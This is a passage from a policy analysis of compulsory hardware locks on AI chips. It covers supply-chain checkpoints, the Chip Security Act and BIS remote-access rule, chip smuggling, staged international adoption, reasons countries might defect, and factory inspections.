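| Stage | Main companies | Governments with the most direct power | Could the company confirm that a chip has the lock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | No |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Yes, if the lock is part of the circuits |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Yes, by testing finished chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | No, but its sales show how many chips to expect |
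| Design and firmware | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Yes, but it would be checking its own work |

ASML's machines print whatever pattern a factory gives them, so ASML could not tell a locked chip from an unlocked one. But it could refuse to supply or service machines for a factory that turned inspectors away. US lawmakers are already seeking more influence over this equipment through the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The bill would give allied governments 150 days to align their own export controls with US ones.

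TSMC is better placed to check, because it works from the chip's layout. With Petrie's hardware lock, an inspector could count the security blocks in the layout and read the three public keys before the factory made any chips. A firmware lock would not appear in the layout, because the designer writes the firmware separately and can change it later. The packager could power up finished chips and confirm that they do not compute without signatures. This test would detect a missing lock but not a hidden way to bypass one.

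Memory makers know nothing about the processors used with their memory, but their sales figures would help inspectors check how many AI chips are made. If each chip uses eight stacks of memory and the three firms sell 80 million stacks in a year, there should be about ten million new chips. Should designers report only 9.5 million, somebody would have to account for the other four million stacks.

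Requiring the lock at the factory would cover every customer, because each chip would have it before anyone decided where to ship it. Taiwan probably wouldn't impose such a rule on TSMC's American customers without Washington's consent. But US rules already affect TSMC. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), fabricators and packagers must presume that certain advanced chips are subject to export controls if the designer is not on an approved or authorized list. In November 2026 the US government narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption. A lock rule could similarly require factories to treat every advanced chip as unlocked until an inspector had certified its design.

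### What China makes for itself

None of this would bind a Chinese designer that used a Chinese factory. Mills puts Chinese manufacturers' share of China's AI server chips at 41%, but that figure doesn't measure the chips' computing power.

Epoch AI ownership figures, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to China, or about 5.5%. Many of those are Nvidia chips. As a rough limit, even if all of them were Chinese-made and had no lock, the signing bodies could still cut the world total by 90%, though not by 99%.

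Although the 5.5% is a small share of the worldwide total, no American government would accept a lock that let China keep using it during a pause that stopped everyone else. It amounts to 1.12 million H100-equivalents, enough for four clusters the size of the one that trained GPT-6 Astra.

### The Chip Security Act

The nearest thing to a compulsory rule is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced to combat smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, as *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Bill Huizenga's office, announced. In June he filed a version for the annual defence bill. This text, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, defines a "chip security mechanism" as a security measure in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one, including:

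- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has permission to keep the chips
- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another reliable organisation that none of the chips are missing
- location checks that exchange signals between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that the Commerce Department decides can show, "with significant confidence", that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern

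Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the department adds. All four kinds of mechanism produce evidence of a chip's location. If the department chose audits, a company could comply by counting its chips from time to time, without modifying them.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound and would apply equally to inspections of locked chips.

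The department would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms and a year to issue a final rule. The committee's version in March would have required the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". By June the text required only what the department itself recommended, which gives officials more room to recommend little.

The June text does not mandate anything like Buterin's lock. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area) or any other mechanism that could hinder how a chip works, or to require hardware changes for location checks. It also does not direct the department to apply any of the rules to chips in the United States, or to apply the mechanism requirements to companies like TSMC, which make chips but do not design them. The department could still require such companies to provide information about exported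 chips.

These clauses list things the law does not require, but they do not prohibit them. The text also leaves the department's other enforcement powers under export law intact. An administration might therefore try to make an off-switch a condition of an export licence, but this would go against the evident wishes of Congress and would apply only to exports.

Parts of the bill would still be useful for a lock. Huizenga's text could supply the definition of "industrial-scale" hardware that Buterin leaves out. It covers controlled AI chips designed or marketed for data centres, and excludes ordinary central processors and chips that route network traffic. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user. Within two years, the department would have to estimate the cost of defeating stronger mechanisms on a large scale, which is the figure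 most needed to judge a lock's tamper resistance.

### Its fate in the defence bill

Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so a measure attached to it has a good chance of becoming law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

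As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, though Bloomberg reported that it could appear that week. Congress could still change the June limits or drop the measures, as it did in 2025 with a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing. If the measures survive and the June timetable holds, exported chips will need some security mechanism by about the end of 2027. The department could later require stronger ones, though possibly not until the end of 2030.

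### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can rent chips in Singapore does not need to smuggle them. On 15 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against such rentals. Its stated purpose is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on access to American technology (BIS 2026).

Since 19 November, data centres have needed a licence to provide "significant" computing on advanced American chips to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that the location of the ultimate parent company counts, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also requires a licence for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, except for qualifying American-owned buyers whose suppliers report the transactions.

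The rule shows that export law can govern what foreign companies do with chips in foreign buildings, and for whom. However, it depends on the data centre's operator to find out who its customers really are and refuse the forbidden ones, and a dishonest operator's chips would keep working.

The rule also has no effect on what most AI developers do. An American laboratory can train any model, however dangerous, on any number of chips in the United States, and a Chinese one can do the same with Huawei chips.

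### What smuggling reveals

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The amounts are uncertain. Huizenga's office cites Justice Department charges, filed in March, that three people conspired to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reports more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China through one set of business ties. That figure is a journalistic finding, and some of the sales may have been legal. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $7 billion would buy roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents,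 which is 1.1% of the world total and 22 times the 10,000 chips that Petrie's hardware lock is meant to protect.

Besides the chips attributed to China, Koopmanschap and Barten count 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies or to owners they can't identify. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of these have no known owner.

Smuggling would undermine a pause less than it undermines export controls. An export rule fails once a chip is smuggled across the border, but a locked chip would still stop working when the signatures stopped, wherever it was. This is the best practical argument for putting the lock in the hardware.

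A requirement to lock chips works only if legal exemptions don't create a supply of unlocked ones. If exported chips had the lock and chips sold in the United States didn't, smugglers would buy in Texas instead of Malaysia. An exemption for one country's army would also give smugglers a source of unlocked chips, though a smaller one.

### From exports to every chip

Buterin objects that export controls depend on trusting one's own side. Locking only exported chips would be a clear example, because the United States could pause its customers' chips while its own kept running. The pause would also be weak, because if half the world's AI computing power stayed in the United States without the lock, the signing bodies could not cut the total by more than half.

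A universal rule therefore needs an American law covering chips that stay in the United States, because export powers do not reach them. The politics behind the Chip Security Act offer little help. Republicans and Democrats agree on keeping American chips from China, and many want to do so to keep the United States ahead. Scott opened the hearing by saying, "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). At the same hearing Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, promised to fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development" of AI. Her aim is closer to Buterin's, but the senators were unanimous only about China.

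If that changed, the lock could be made compulsory in stages. The United States could first require it by law on every data-centre chip that an American company designs, whether sold at home or abroad. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could then make the lock a condition of fabricating and packaging chips and of selling memory and chipmaking equipment. Finally, China and the United States could agree to lock the chips each makes for itself and let inspectors check that they had done so.

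### Why a country might defect

During the American stage, companies would hurry to buy unlocked chips before the deadline, and the armed forces would ask for an exemption. Foreign buyers who dislike the lock could turn to Chinese suppliers. Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department waive its requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and if other export powers cannot deal with competing foreign chips. If a lock law had a similar clause, someone would probably request a waiver as soon as Huawei won a large order.

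The order of the stages creates a worse problem, because under the 3-of-3 rule any one signing body could stop every American chip while Chinese chips still had no lock. Congress would be foolish to allow that. Waiting for China to go first would also fail, because China would have the same reason to refuse.

The bodies could avoid this problem by issuing signatures far in advance at first. For example, they could sign week numbers and top up the supply every month, so that chip owners always held signatures for at least the next 11 months. If a body refused to continue, the United States would then have 11 months' warning. As other countries joined, the bodies would shorten the supply to a single week. The chips would check the same keys throughout, so they would need no new firmware. The system could not handle an emergency in its early years, but it couldn't do that anyway while most chips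 had no lock.

Allied governments would have different reasons to hold back. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, and any ally that delayed its own rule could attract orders from companies that wanted unlocked chips. Faisal reports that negotiators have already softened the MATCH Act, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of being banned from servicing them. Allies would probably win similar concessions over a lock, and each concession could leave some factory outside the system.

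China would have the strongest reason to refuse the lock, because it would gain most from staying out once everyone else had it. It also sees American chip laws as hostile. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's reaction in July to the plan for the defence bill. The United States and its allies would have to offer China something, most obviously the access they now deny it. They could sell it advanced locked chips, and perhaps sell better lithography machines to Chinese factories that accepted inspectors.

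That would mean reversing much of the policy that Congress is about to put into law. It would also be risky, because if the agreement later collapsed, China would have more computing power and better factories. The signing bodies could shut down the locked chips China had bought, but only by shutting down everyone else's too.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Each side would want proof that the other's factories put the lock on every AI chip and that all the chips contained the same three keys. It would also want a count of the older, unlocked chips, and some assurance that neither army had a private supply.

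The count of new chips would have to be accurate. Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers. If each wafer produced 50 working AI chips, 200 undeclared wafers would be enough for 10,000 unlocked chips. That would be less than 1% of a month's output at a factory that processed 30,000 wafers a month. Inspectors would need to watch production continuously and compare it with deliveries of memory, including memory from Chinese manufacturers.

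Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today because the process is too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Even a factory for simpler chips would be easier to detect than a small hidden data centre. They propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out objections based on sovereignty.

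The United States and China would both have serious objections to inspections. An inspector who could verify every wafer would see manufacturing methods that the United States has spent years trying to keep from China, and China would suspect American inspectors of looking for weaknesses in its own industry. Inspectors from neutral countries could protect manufacturing methods by taking random chips at the factory gate and examining them elsewhere. Those samples would show whether declared chips had the lock, but inspectors would still need access to the production line to make sure that the factory was not also shipping undeclared chips.
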